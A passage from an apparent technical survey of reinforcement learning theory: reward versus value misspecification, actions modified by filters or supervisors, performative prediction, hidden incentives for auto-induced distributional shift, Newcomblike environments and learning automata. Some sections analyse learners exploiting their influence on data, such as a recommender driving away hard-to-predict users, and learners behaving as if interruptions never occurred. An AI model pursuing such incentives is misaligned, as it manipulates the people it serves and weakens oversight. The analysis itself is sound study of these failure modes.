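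Choices between clips of equal length can't reveal whether every estimated score is off by the same constant, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted choice. Suppose that Finish ends an episode and has an optimal advantage of 0, while Wander returns to the same state and has an optimal advantage of −1. If the model's estimates are both 1.5 too high, the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. A learner that takes the action with the highest immediate score still finishes, but one that maximises the discounted total with γ = 0.9 wanders forever, because wandering is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 and finishing is worth only 1.5.

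A constant that is too low instead makes a learner end episodes that it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the scores in 1,080 runs on small gridworlds, with simulated preferences. The results differed in 75 runs, and the direction of the difference matched this explanation in 73 of them. They reduced the error by extending the clips past the end of the episode with zero-reward steps, which moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

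Their analysis also suggests another interpretation of chatbot fine-tuning. The usual method optimises each reply in a conversation for its own score, as if the discount factor between turns were 0. This ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation if the scores are rewards, but if they are optimal advantages, choosing the reply with the highest score is the right policy for the whole conversation. The code is the same in both cases, and which description is correct depends on how the annotators made their choices. Knox and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the mistake-based account fits human preferences better, but do not test it on people who compare chatbot replies.

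### Mistaking value for reward

The harm is greater if people's choices reflect the value of the situation an action leads to, and training treats that value as reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse an environment with three states. A common state has a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. Success leads to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where the learner can stay or move on. Moving on leads to a goal state with a reward of M, and then back to the common state.

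With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, the best policy always tries to move, and its average reward per step is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or 0.97. A state's value is the sum of reward minus this average over all future steps from that state under the best policy. Relative to the common state, the intermediate state has a value of 97 and the goal 99. The intermediate state has a high value despite its reward of −1 because it is one step from the goal.

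A learner that receives these values as rewards stays in the intermediate state and collects 97 at every step. It would average only about 1.9 per step if it went round the circuit, because it would spend nearly all its time in the common state. By staying in the intermediate state, it earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this environment.

A small error is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

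(1 − β) × reward + β × value

for some β above 0. With the numbers here, the learner stays in the intermediate state if β is just over 0.02. They prove that for any fixed β, however small, the same failure occurs if M is large enough and ε small enough.

Standard training can produce the extreme case, β = 1. Suppose people compare two single steps from the same state and judge each step by the value of the state it leads to. Training fits a reward function as if they had judged by reward, so it turns differences in value into differences in learned reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

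The optimal advantage would have been a safe reward signal in this environment. Staying in the intermediate state has an advantage of −1.97 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so a learner rewarded with advantages would keep moving.

Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever a learner can rarely reach the valuable outcome but can stay in a promising state that is worth little in itself. They point to an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward stopped at the top rung of a ladder and never collected the key needed to finish the level. They also say that real learned rewards are unlikely to match their formula exactly. The experiment therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't confirm the theorem.

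### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Algorithms can also behave differently when everyone agrees on what the reward means. A robot's motor may slip, a safety filter may replace a command, or a supervisor may take over, so the executed action differs from the one the policy chose. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) distinguishes the virtual policy, which the learner outputs, from the empirical policy, which is the resulting pattern of executed actions. In the paper's setting, the learner observes the executed action and updates its estimate for that action.

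They consider four criteria that a policy might satisfy when learning ends:

- *Reward maximisation*: the virtual policy earns the highest expected return, with all the changes to its actions in force. Methods that try out whole policies and keep the best ones, such as evolution strategies, aim for this.
- *Bellman optimality*: Q(s, a) equals the reward plus γ times the average of max Q(s′, ·), and the policy takes the action with the highest Q. This is the criterion of Q-learning.
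- *Virtual policy value*: Q(s, a) equals the reward plus γ times the average of Q(s′, a′), where a′ is a draw from the virtual policy, and the policy again takes the action with the highest Q. An algorithm that they call virtual Sarsa uses this version.
- *Empirical policy value*: the equation is the same, except that a′ is the action executed in s′. Empirical Sarsa uses this version.

In an ordinary problem, the chosen action is always executed, and all four criteria lead to the same best policies. Two small examples with no discounting show how the criteria lead to different best policies when the executed action can differ from the chosen one.

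In the first example, a fault can occur only after the learner's first choice. The learner first chooses between Long, which gives a reward of 6 and ends the episode, and Short, which gives no reward and leads to a ledge. On the ledge the learner can choose Step, which gives 10, but a fifth of the time a fault executes Fall instead, which gives −20. Short is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, so Long is better.

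Q-learning correctly estimates Step at 10 and Fall at −20 because it credits each payoff to the executed action. It then scores Short by the best action on the ledge, which gives 10. Virtual Sarsa scores Short by the action its policy would choose there, which is Step, so the score is also 10. Empirical Sarsa scores Short by the actions executed on the ledge, which gives 4.

In the second example, the fault affects the current choice. Fast gives a reward of 5, but half the time a fault executes Stall instead, which gives 0. Slow always gives 3. Choosing Fast therefore gives only 2.5 on average, but executing it always gives 5, so all three value-based methods estimate its value at 5 and choose it. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the fault when it estimates the value of the next action, but here there is no next action.

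| | Fault later: Short against Long | Fault now: Fast against Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 against 6, picks Short | 5 against 3, picks Fast |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 against 6, picks Short | 5 against 3, picks Fast |
| Empirical Sarsa | 4 against 6, picks Long | 5 against 3, picks Fast |
| Direct maximisation of return | 4 against 6, picks Long | 2.5 against 3, picks Slow |

In the second example, the value-based methods implicitly optimise the payout that each action would bring if it were always executed. Langlois and Everitt prove this in general for Q-learning's criterion and for the virtual criterion. The policies that satisfy each criterion are exactly the optimal policies for a version of the environment in which nothing changes the learner's actions, even though all the training data come from the version with changes.

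### Convergence, and a criterion with no solution

These results describe where learning could end. Langlois and Everitt also prove that the algorithms get there under the usual conditions for Q-learning with a table. Step sizes must shrink suitably, for example as 1 divided by the number of visits, and the algorithm must try every action in every state infinitely often. Q-learning then converges to the best values for the unaltered environment. Virtual Sarsa does too, if its policy gradually stops exploring and comes to always choose the action with the highest estimated value. Empirical Sarsa converges under the same conditions as virtual Sarsa if its criterion has a solution.

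The requirement to try everything is harder to meet than usual because an action counts as tried only if it is executed. A learner that chooses a random action a tenth of the time would normally try everything eventually, but it will never learn about an action that a filter always blocks.

The criterion for empirical Sarsa may have no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one state, three actions and γ = 0.9. Action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, action 2 gives −2 and ends it, and action 3 gives 1 and returns to the same state. The environment replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy chooses action 3 with probability 1.

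Suppose the policy chooses action 3 with a probability below 1 and otherwise chooses action 1. Nothing interferes, so action 3 is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is more than the 2 from action 1. The criterion then requires the policy to choose action 3 with certainty. But if it does, the next executed action will be action 2, and action 3 is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. Action 1 is now better, so this policy also fails the criterion. Choosing action 2 deliberately is always worse than choosing action 1, so no policy satisfies the criterion.

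An algorithm can therefore have a precise update rule and a precise stopping condition that nothing satisfies. Empirical Sarsa's estimates can still converge if the learner explores less and less but never stops completely, because it then never triggers the interference. Its estimate for action 3 would approach 10, the value of choosing that action forever. However, the policy it approaches would earn −2 if the learner ever adopted it in full.

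### Whisky and gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small environments for testing reinforcement learners, contains the best-known test of these differences. Recent work such as *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) still uses a version of it. The learner has to walk to a piece of gold worth 50. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5, after which 90% of its moves are random. The intended behaviour is to walk around the flask. At a discount factor of 0.99, a delay of about ten steps reduces the value of the gold by 5, so drinking is a mistake if the random moves delay the learner by more than that.

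In the original experiments, Sarsa avoided the whisky and Q-learning drank it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* attributes this to Sarsa being an on-policy algorithm, which evaluates the policy the learner is following, including its flaws. Q-learning is off-policy, so it evaluates the best policy assuming the learner can follow it, and after a drink the best policy is still to walk straight to the gold.

Langlois and Everitt tested this explanation by adding virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy because it evaluates its own current policy. They reduced the grid to four squares by two and limited episodes to 100 steps. As before, a random move replaced the learner's choice 90% of the time after a drink. Random moves do less damage on such a small grid, so Langlois and Everitt biased them away from the gold, with 40% going left, 40% down, and 10% in each of the other directions.

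Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to avoid it. Every training run of a given algorithm gave the same result. Virtual Sarsa behaved like Q-learning even though virtual Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy. The on-policy/off-policy distinction also does not separate empirical Sarsa from evolution strategies. Both are on-policy and avoid the whisky, but their criteria differ when the fault affects the current action, as in the choice between Fast and Slow.

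We can predict the result from which next action the algorithm uses when it estimates future reward. Standard Sarsa doesn't need to specify whether this is the action the policy chose or the one the environment executed, because the two are normally the same. Two programmers could therefore implement Sarsa differently and pass the same tests on ordinary problems, but get opposite behaviour in this one.

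The same division applies to supervision and interruption. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning and a modified Sarsa learn as if no interruptions occurred, while ordinary Sarsa does not. Langlois and Everitt later extended this result.

### Which action receives the credit

A designer can change which faults an algorithm accounts for by changing which action the code records. So far the learner has credited each payoff to the executed action. If it credits the chosen action instead, the fault becomes part of the environment, like a slippery floor. In the earlier examples, Q-learning would then estimate Step at 4 and Fast at 2.5, and correctly pick Long and Slow. Langlois and Everitt note that the same change would make Q-learning and virtual Sarsa avoid the whisky. The change works only if the fault depends on just the state and the chosen action, so it does not work for a fault that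 depends on the rest of the policy, such as the one that responds to certainty.

The recorded action matters for policy-gradient methods too, because the REINFORCE identity requires the actions to be sampled from π. If the code records the chosen action and the fault depends only on that action and the state, the identity still holds, and the expected update is the gradient of the true return. If the code records the executed action, the samples come from a different distribution and the identity fails in general. Subtracting a constant from the reward can then change the expected update, because the average of ∇log π over executed actions need not be zero.

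Langlois and Everitt included REINFORCE in one further experiment, a single choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment executes each action with a probability proportional to e^(−3π(a)), where π(a) is the policy's probability of choosing that action, so the actions the policy makes unlikely are executed more often. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa chose the first action every time and received an average reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy gave the worst action a probability of 0.65 and received 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices almost equally between the first two actions and received −0.54, the lowest reward of all. Langlois and Everitt leave to future work the question of what REINFORCE optimises when the environment modifies its actions.

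## When the learner changes its own data

A learner can change its environment in ways that alter its future training data. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative because they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Predictions can also affect which cases enter the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a lender whose records cover only the loans it approved.

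A learner that influences its own data can lower its loss by predicting outcomes better or by making them easier to predict. The loss function doesn't distinguish between the two, so the rest of the training loop determines which one the learner does.

### A forecast that moves its own target

Suppose a company publishes a forecast θ, and the outcome then has mean 1 + 0.5θ and variance 1 + 0.25θ². The loss is the squared error. If the company starts with a forecast of 0, the outcomes average 1, so retraining on them gives a forecast of 1. Publishing 1 raises the average outcome to 1.5, which becomes the next forecast. Each round halves the remaining distance to 2, where the forecast equals the average outcome. At a forecast of 2, the expected squared error is also 2, all of it from the outcome's variance.

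A company that took its influence into account would minimise

(1 − 0.5θ)² + 1 + 0.25θ² = 2 − θ + 0.5θ²

The error is lowest at θ = 1, where it is 1.5. A forecast of 1 is too low by 0.5 on average, but it makes the outcomes less variable. Retraining reaches 1 in its first round and then moves away from it, so the error rises to 1.63, then 1.78, and eventually 2, even though every round picks the best forecast for the latest data.

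Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it produces itself. In the example, 2 is stable and 1 is optimal.

The difference comes from a missing term in the gradient. If φ is the forecast that produced the data, the expected loss is (1 + 0.5φ − θ)² + 1 + 0.25φ². Gradient descent on the latest data differentiates this with respect to θ alone, so when φ = θ, the downhill direction is 2 − θ. Including the effect of θ through φ changes it to 1 − θ. TD learning omits a similar term, but here the missing dependence runs through the company's customers, so the software can't differentiate it.

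One could estimate the missing term with the REINFORCE identity, which uses the slope of the data's log probability with respect to the published parameters. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) calls this slope the distributional score and treats estimating it as a key step towards valid confidence regions for models retrained on data they have influenced.

Retraining also ignores the forecast's effect on the variance. If the variance were 1 + 2θ², retraining would still settle at 2, with an error of 9, although a forecast of 0.22 would have an error of 1.89.

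Checking predictions against outcomes would not expose the problem, because the stable forecast is right on average, unlike the optimal one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and examines whether such predictors are valuable. In the forecast example, the stable forecast has a higher error than the optimal one.

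The optimal forecast can also be too extreme. In a numerical version of a coin-flipping example from Perdomo and colleagues, the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θ and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 0.75, which is correct. The optimal forecast is 0.83, which raises the true probability to only 0.77 but makes the coin more predictable.

### When retraining converges

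Perdomo and colleagues measure the model's influence by a sensitivity ε. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the distributions they produce may differ by at most ε times that distance. (The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.) The loss must have a curvature of at least c in every direction, and its gradient may change by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data. Retraining then converges to a unique stable point if

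ε < c/β

This report writes c for the constant that Perdomo and colleagues call γ, because γ is already the discount factor here. For the squared error, c and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. If the outcomes in the forecast example are normally distributed, ε is at most about 0.71, so the theorem applies.

Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, and no stable forecast exists. Even a tiny influence on the outcome can prevent convergence if the loss has no curvature. Let the loss be yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y be εθ for a small positive ε. If θ is positive, so is y, and retraining sets θ to −1. This makes y negative, so the next round of retraining sets θ to 1.

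Whether the learner converges can also depend on how far it moves in each round. Suppose a company forecasts changes of x and y in the sales of two products, and the average changes are then 1 + y and 1 − x. Full retraining from (0, 0) goes to (1, 1), (2, 0), (1, −1) and back to (0, 0), and repeats forever. Small gradient steps follow (1 + y − x, 1 − x − y), which is the spiral from the symmetry test with its centre moved to (1, 0), so they converge to that point. The sensitivity in this example is 1, just outside the range that the theorem covers.

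Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable point and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/c, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The bound does not cover the forecast example, because the squared error has no finite L if outcomes are unbounded. Minimising the performative risk directly is harder, because that risk can curve downwards even if the loss is strongly convex.

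*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses outcomes whose mean is a fixed signal plus b times the model's prediction. In the forecast example, the signal is 1 and b is 0.5. Adding a penalty δθ² to the squared error changes each round of retraining to θ ← (1 + bθ)/(1 + δ), which converges whenever |b| < 1 + δ. Retraining therefore converges for any b if the penalty is large enough.

The penalty also changes the forecast that retraining settles on. With δ = 0.5, the forecast settles at 1. This happens to be the performative optimum, but choosing δ to reach it would require knowing how the forecast affects the variance. If b is 3, retraining without a penalty runs through 0, 1, 4, 13 and so on. With a penalty of δ = 3, it settles at 1, although the only stable forecast for the original loss is −0.5. Hardt's guarantee concerns the direction of the fixed signal. That direction is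 positive here, and the penalised forecast recovers it.

Similar loops arise when language models train on text that earlier models wrote. Hardt studies repeated training on mixtures of real and generated data. In the simplest case, a fraction m of each round's data comes from the previous model, and the new model reproduces the mixture exactly. The first model's influence is then multiplied by m each round. With 80% generated text, 11% of that influence remains after ten rounds, while with only generated text all of it remains.

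### Incentives that stay hidden

In the forecast example, ignoring the influence on the data makes the company's forecasts less accurate. But designers sometimes want a learner to ignore such influence. A news site might train a recommender to predict what its users will click. The recommender could improve its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict, which the site doesn't want.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study when learners do this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. It can be desirable, as when a collision warning leads a driver to brake. To separate the cases that matter, Krueger and colleagues use three terms:

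- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

In the forecast example, there is an incentive to publish 1, but retraining hides it. A learner that doesn't pursue an incentive may be too small, poorly trained or unlucky, so its behaviour doesn't prove that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

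The supervised test has no inputs. The learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean 0, and the loss is the squared error. The second number has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², except that it is 0 if the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5. The best predictions for the current step are (0, 0), with a total expected squared error of 1 + σ². Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number gives a total of about 1.25, which is better in the long run if σ² exceeds 0.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes these higher predictions.

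The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous action:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. The learner uses REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so it should maximise only the current reward, which means defecting. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

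Let p be the probability of defecting, given by the logistic function of a single parameter. Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward at the current step, so the expected update is 0.5αp(1 − p) towards defection. The average reward per step under a fixed policy is −p/2, so REINFORCE performs gradient ascent on p/2, the negative of the long-run average reward. The designers want this reversal here, whereas the same kind of reversal was a failure in Nota and Thomas's example.

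### What population-based training adds

Population-based training (PBT), which engineers use to tune settings such as the step size, trains many learners in parallel. After every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters, and randomly adjusts the settings. Krueger and colleagues added PBT to both tests without changing the loss or the reward, and judged each learner only by its performance on the last step before the comparison.

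Learners almost never failed either test without PBT, but they often failed both when trained with PBT and a large population. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found more failures with larger populations and shorter intervals between comparisons.

This happens because PBT compares whole policies. A learner that usually cooperates has probably cooperated on the previous step, so its latest reward tends to be higher. That reward averages −p/2, so copying the best learners lowers p. REINFORCE uses the same reward but raises p.

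This happens even if PBT compares the learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues begin with five learners that always cooperate, and then one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so PBT replaces another learner with a copy of it. Once both defectors have defected on the previous step, each earns −0.5. Working through the rules for a few more rounds shows that PBT replaces both with cooperators.

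A longer time horizon can have the same effect. Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE learner that adjusted the first one's parameters to raise the sum of its last T rewards. Some cooperation appeared when T was greater than 1, but not when T was 1.

### Why Q-learning can cooperate without foresight

Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 can also fail the test, even without an outer loop. The learner can't observe its previous action, so it keeps one estimate for each action, the average of all the rewards that followed that action. It explores a tenth of the time and otherwise picks the action with the higher estimate.

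In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time, with its estimates for cooperating and defecting both near −0.07. In the other 20 it learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. To produce the cooperative runs, which count as failures, Krueger and colleagues set the initial state to "cooperated" and gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. Once established, cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, though they have not proved that it lasts forever.

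An occasional defection after cooperating earns 0.5, which raises the estimate for defecting until the learner switches to it. Further defections earn −0.5, so the estimate soon falls and the learner switches back to cooperating. The reported numbers fit this account. If both estimates are −0.07, the average reward is also −0.07, so the learner must defect about 14% of the time. Krueger and colleagues reported cooperation rates of 80–90% in the failures they plotted.

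So setting the discount factor to 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. It removes future rewards from the update, but the rewards the learner averages still depend on its earlier actions.

### Where context swapping works

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy at each step. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner to arrive. Copying the best learners then favours defection, just as REINFORCE does. In the forecast example, swapping would score each forecast on outcomes that another forecast had influenced, so selection would favour 2 instead of 1.

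For this to work with PBT, N should exceed the interval T, so that no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison. The copies also must not influence each other. Swapping reduced failures on both tests to near the level without PBT, and all the Q-learning runs passed. The main exception was a population of 10 compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time, possibly because in a small population the next learner to arrive is often a copy of the one that cooperated.

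It did not work in a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page made users more interested in similar articles. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much they liked what they saw. Each recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks, and PBT compared 20 of them by accuracy every ten steps.

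Over 20 trials, PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and the users' interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of user left. Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes when combined with PBT, and it slowed learning without PBT. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies of the site diverging, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in the next.

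The simulation is built so that users' interests shift, so the evidence for a revealed incentive is that PBT increased the shift. Faster learning alone might also increase it, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. They found that PBT caused more shift above 60% accuracy and less below it. This comparison is not fully convincing, because users are easier to predict when a site has only one type, so accuracy is partly a result of the shift. The results also depended on the mix of users changing faster than their interests did.

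### Rewards that depend on the policy

When a learner's policy is steady, its previous action is a random draw from that policy, so the rewards in the prisoner's dilemma test effectively depend on the policy itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation in general. It gives the example of self-driving cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars, so always driving carefully works less well than an experiment with occasional careful driving would suggest.

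The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A person can take a closed box, or take both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the person to leave the clear one. In Bell and colleagues' simplified version, a learner that takes only the closed box with probability c earns 10c on average when it does so and 5 + 10c when it takes both. Dividing these rewards by 10 and subtracting 1 gives c − 1 and c − 0.5, the average rewards for cooperating and defecting in Krueger and colleagues' test.

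Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. But the average reward is 5 + 5c, so the best policy is to always take one box. Bell and colleagues show that value-based learners can't converge to this policy. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available while that policy is in force. Suppose that a learner's policy converges, that its value estimates become accurate, and that it ends up taking only the actions with the highest estimated value. Then the limiting policy must be ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting, because otherwise the learner would eventually estimate a higher value for another action. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5 instead of the 10 from always taking one.

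The result covers tabular Q-learning and Sarsa under the usual convergence conditions, if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. If a learner stops exploring, only the actions it still takes have to be equally good. It could then settle on taking one box because it no longer tries taking both.

This theorem restricts where a policy can settle. A learner whose policy never settles can still spend most of its time on an action that is not ratifiable. The policies in the cooperative Q-learning runs kept switching, so those runs do not contradict the theorem.

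Policy-gradient methods can have the same problem. If π(a) is the probability of each action and R(a, θ) its average reward, the gradient of the average reward is

Σ R ∇π + Σ π ∇R

REINFORCE estimates only the first sum. In Newcomb's problem, with c set by one parameter as before, the first sum is −5c(1 − c) and the second is 10c(1 − c). The expected update therefore makes taking both boxes more likely, whereas following the true gradient would make taking one box more likely. The second sum, which REINFORCE omits, is the policy's influence on its own rewards, like the missing term in the forecast example.

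*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly instead of only learning action values. PBT already does this, which is why it finds cooperation. That is a success only if the designers wanted the learner to use its influence.

### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. Langlois and Everitt's example with no solution relied on a jump at probability 1. But a learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death predicts the traveller's policy and goes to the city he expects the traveller to choose. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time.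 A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't converge to this policy.

A softmax learner can. It gives each action a probability that increases smoothly with its estimated value, and it favours the highest-valued actions more strongly as a parameter called the temperature falls. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of the problem in which the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. It converged reliably to that policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. They also constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. A softmax learner near that policy tends to move away from it, and they prove that the learner's policy almost surely does not converge to it.

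In another example from Bell and colleagues, the learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses its actions with the same probabilities as the learner. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In experiments, the learners kept cycling between the three actions, and for one of the two types of learner the cycles grew longer over time. The researchers conjecture that neither type converges, but have not proved it.

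Convergence would be worse for this learner than always playing rock. The only ratifiable policy plays each action a third of the time, which earns −3 on average, the lowest of any policy. Always playing rock earns 0 because the opponent always plays rock too. That policy is not ratifiable, since paper would beat rock.

### Stable policies in reinforcement learning

Research on performative reinforcement learning applies the idea of stability to whole environments. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it. The usual method is repeated retraining. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out the objective for each round:

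Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)²

Here d(s, a) measures how often the new policy would take action a in state s, and the rewards and transitions come from the environment that the last policy produced. The penalty favours policies that spread their visits across states and actions. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic proved in 2023 that a regularised method of this kind converges if the environment responds only weakly to changes in the policy.

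Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks what remains possible without that assumption. The learner may draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. For prediction problems, Farina and Perdomo had shown that a suitable mixture is always stable on average. For reinforcement learning, Mandal finds that what is possible depends on how stability is defined.

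A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would do better on average in the environments that the mixture produces. Local stability is weaker because it weights possible improvements in each state by how often the deployed policies visit that state. For example, in the two-step episode used earlier to test the shortened policy gradient, a learner might always stop at once but have a policy that would choose "leave" in the second state. Changing only the first choice gains nothing, and the second state has no weight because the learner never visits it. The policy is therefore locally stable, although continuing and then taking the reward would be worth 0.9 at a discount factor of 0.9.

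Mandal gives an algorithm that approaches local stability however the environment responds, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. But in at least one environment, every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. If the transition probabilities can vary only within a range ε, a second algorithm approaches global stability to within a gap of order γε/(1 − γ)³. Mandal also proves that no algorithm that learns only from sampled episodes can guarantee a gap smaller than order γε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the first expression is 100 times the second.

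Even a globally stable mixture need not be performatively optimal, because under the definition of global stability each alternative policy is evaluated in environments that other policies produced. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the optimum instead. Mandal notes that existing guarantees of reaching it require extra conditions, such as a sufficiently strong regulariser or a particular form of policy.

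## Analysing a learning algorithm as a stochastic process

Some of the learners in the last section never settled, and others settled on a policy that earned less than the alternatives. One can still predict what such a learner will do without assuming that it maximises anything. At any moment, the code and the environment determine the probability of each possible change to the parameters. A sequence of random changes of this kind is a stochastic process, and one can analyse it in five steps:

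1. List everything that affects the next update. Together these make up the state.
2. Write down each possible change to the state and its probability.
3. Average the changes to get the drift, which is the expected update divided by the step size. Then compute the variance around that average.
4. Find the fixed points, any cycles, and any absorbing states, which are states that the learner can't leave.
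5. Work out how often the learner visits each state in the long run, or how likely it is to end in each absorbing state.

The parameters alone are rarely the full state, because an optimiser with momentum also stores information about earlier gradients. Two copies of a model with identical parameters can move in opposite directions on the same batch if their momentum points in opposite directions. The state should also include the number of steps taken so far if the step size shrinks over time, and anything in the environment that the learner has changed, such as the previous action in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

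### A rule that keeps choosing the worse action

Learning automata are among the simplest learners. They store only the probability of each action, and adjust it after each success or failure.

Suppose action A succeeds 80% of the time and action B 60% of the time, and let p be the probability of choosing A. The linear reward-penalty rule moves p a fraction α of the way towards 1 when A succeeds or B fails, and the same fraction of the way towards 0 when A fails or B succeeds.

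| Event | Probability | New value of p |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 0.8p | p + α(1 − p) |
| A fails | 0.2p | p − αp |
| B succeeds | 0.6(1 − p) | p − αp |
| B fails | 0.4(1 − p) | p + α(1 − p) |

Multiplying each change by its probability, adding them up and dividing by α gives the drift:

0.4(1 − p) − 0.2p

This is zero at p = 2/3. B fails twice as often as A, so the two terms balance when the learner chooses A twice as often as B. At that point it succeeds 73.3% of the time, although always choosing A would succeed 80% of the time.

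With a single parameter, the drift is always the gradient of some function. Here the function is

−½ [0.2p² + 0.4(1 − p)²]

For each action, this function multiplies the chance of failure by the square of the probability of choosing the action. Nobody chose it as a goal, and a designer would probably say that the rule learns which action works best. The same learner also moves downhill on −0.4 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which has its minimum at the same value of p. We can predict the average path from the drift alone, so we don't have to decide which function is the objective.

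*Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal* (Armstrong, 2026) gives the general result for two actions. If they fail with probabilities c₁ and c₂, the learner's probability of choosing the first action settles around p = c₂/(c₁ + c₂). The loss is small when the best action is very reliable. If that action succeeds at least 95% of the time, the learner gets at most 4.8% fewer successes than it would by always choosing it. Smaller steps don't reduce the loss, because the drift is still zero at the same p.

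With three or more actions, the result also depends on how the code redistributes the probability that an action loses when it fails. The linear rule divides it equally among the other actions, while a variant that Armstrong analyses divides it in proportion to their current probabilities. The two rules are identical when there are only two actions. If three actions have failure chances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the linear rule settles at choosing them with probabilities of 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13. The variant settles at 0.75, 0.25 and 0, dropping the worst action entirely.

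### When a differential equation describes the path

If the step size is small, the randomness mostly cancels out. Over 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.001, a steady drift can move a parameter by an amount of order 1. Independent random errors of size 0.001 add up to only about 0.03 over the same period, because their total grows with the square root of the number of updates. The learner therefore stays close to the path of an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which for the reward-penalty rule is

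dp/dt = 0.4(1 − p) − 0.2p

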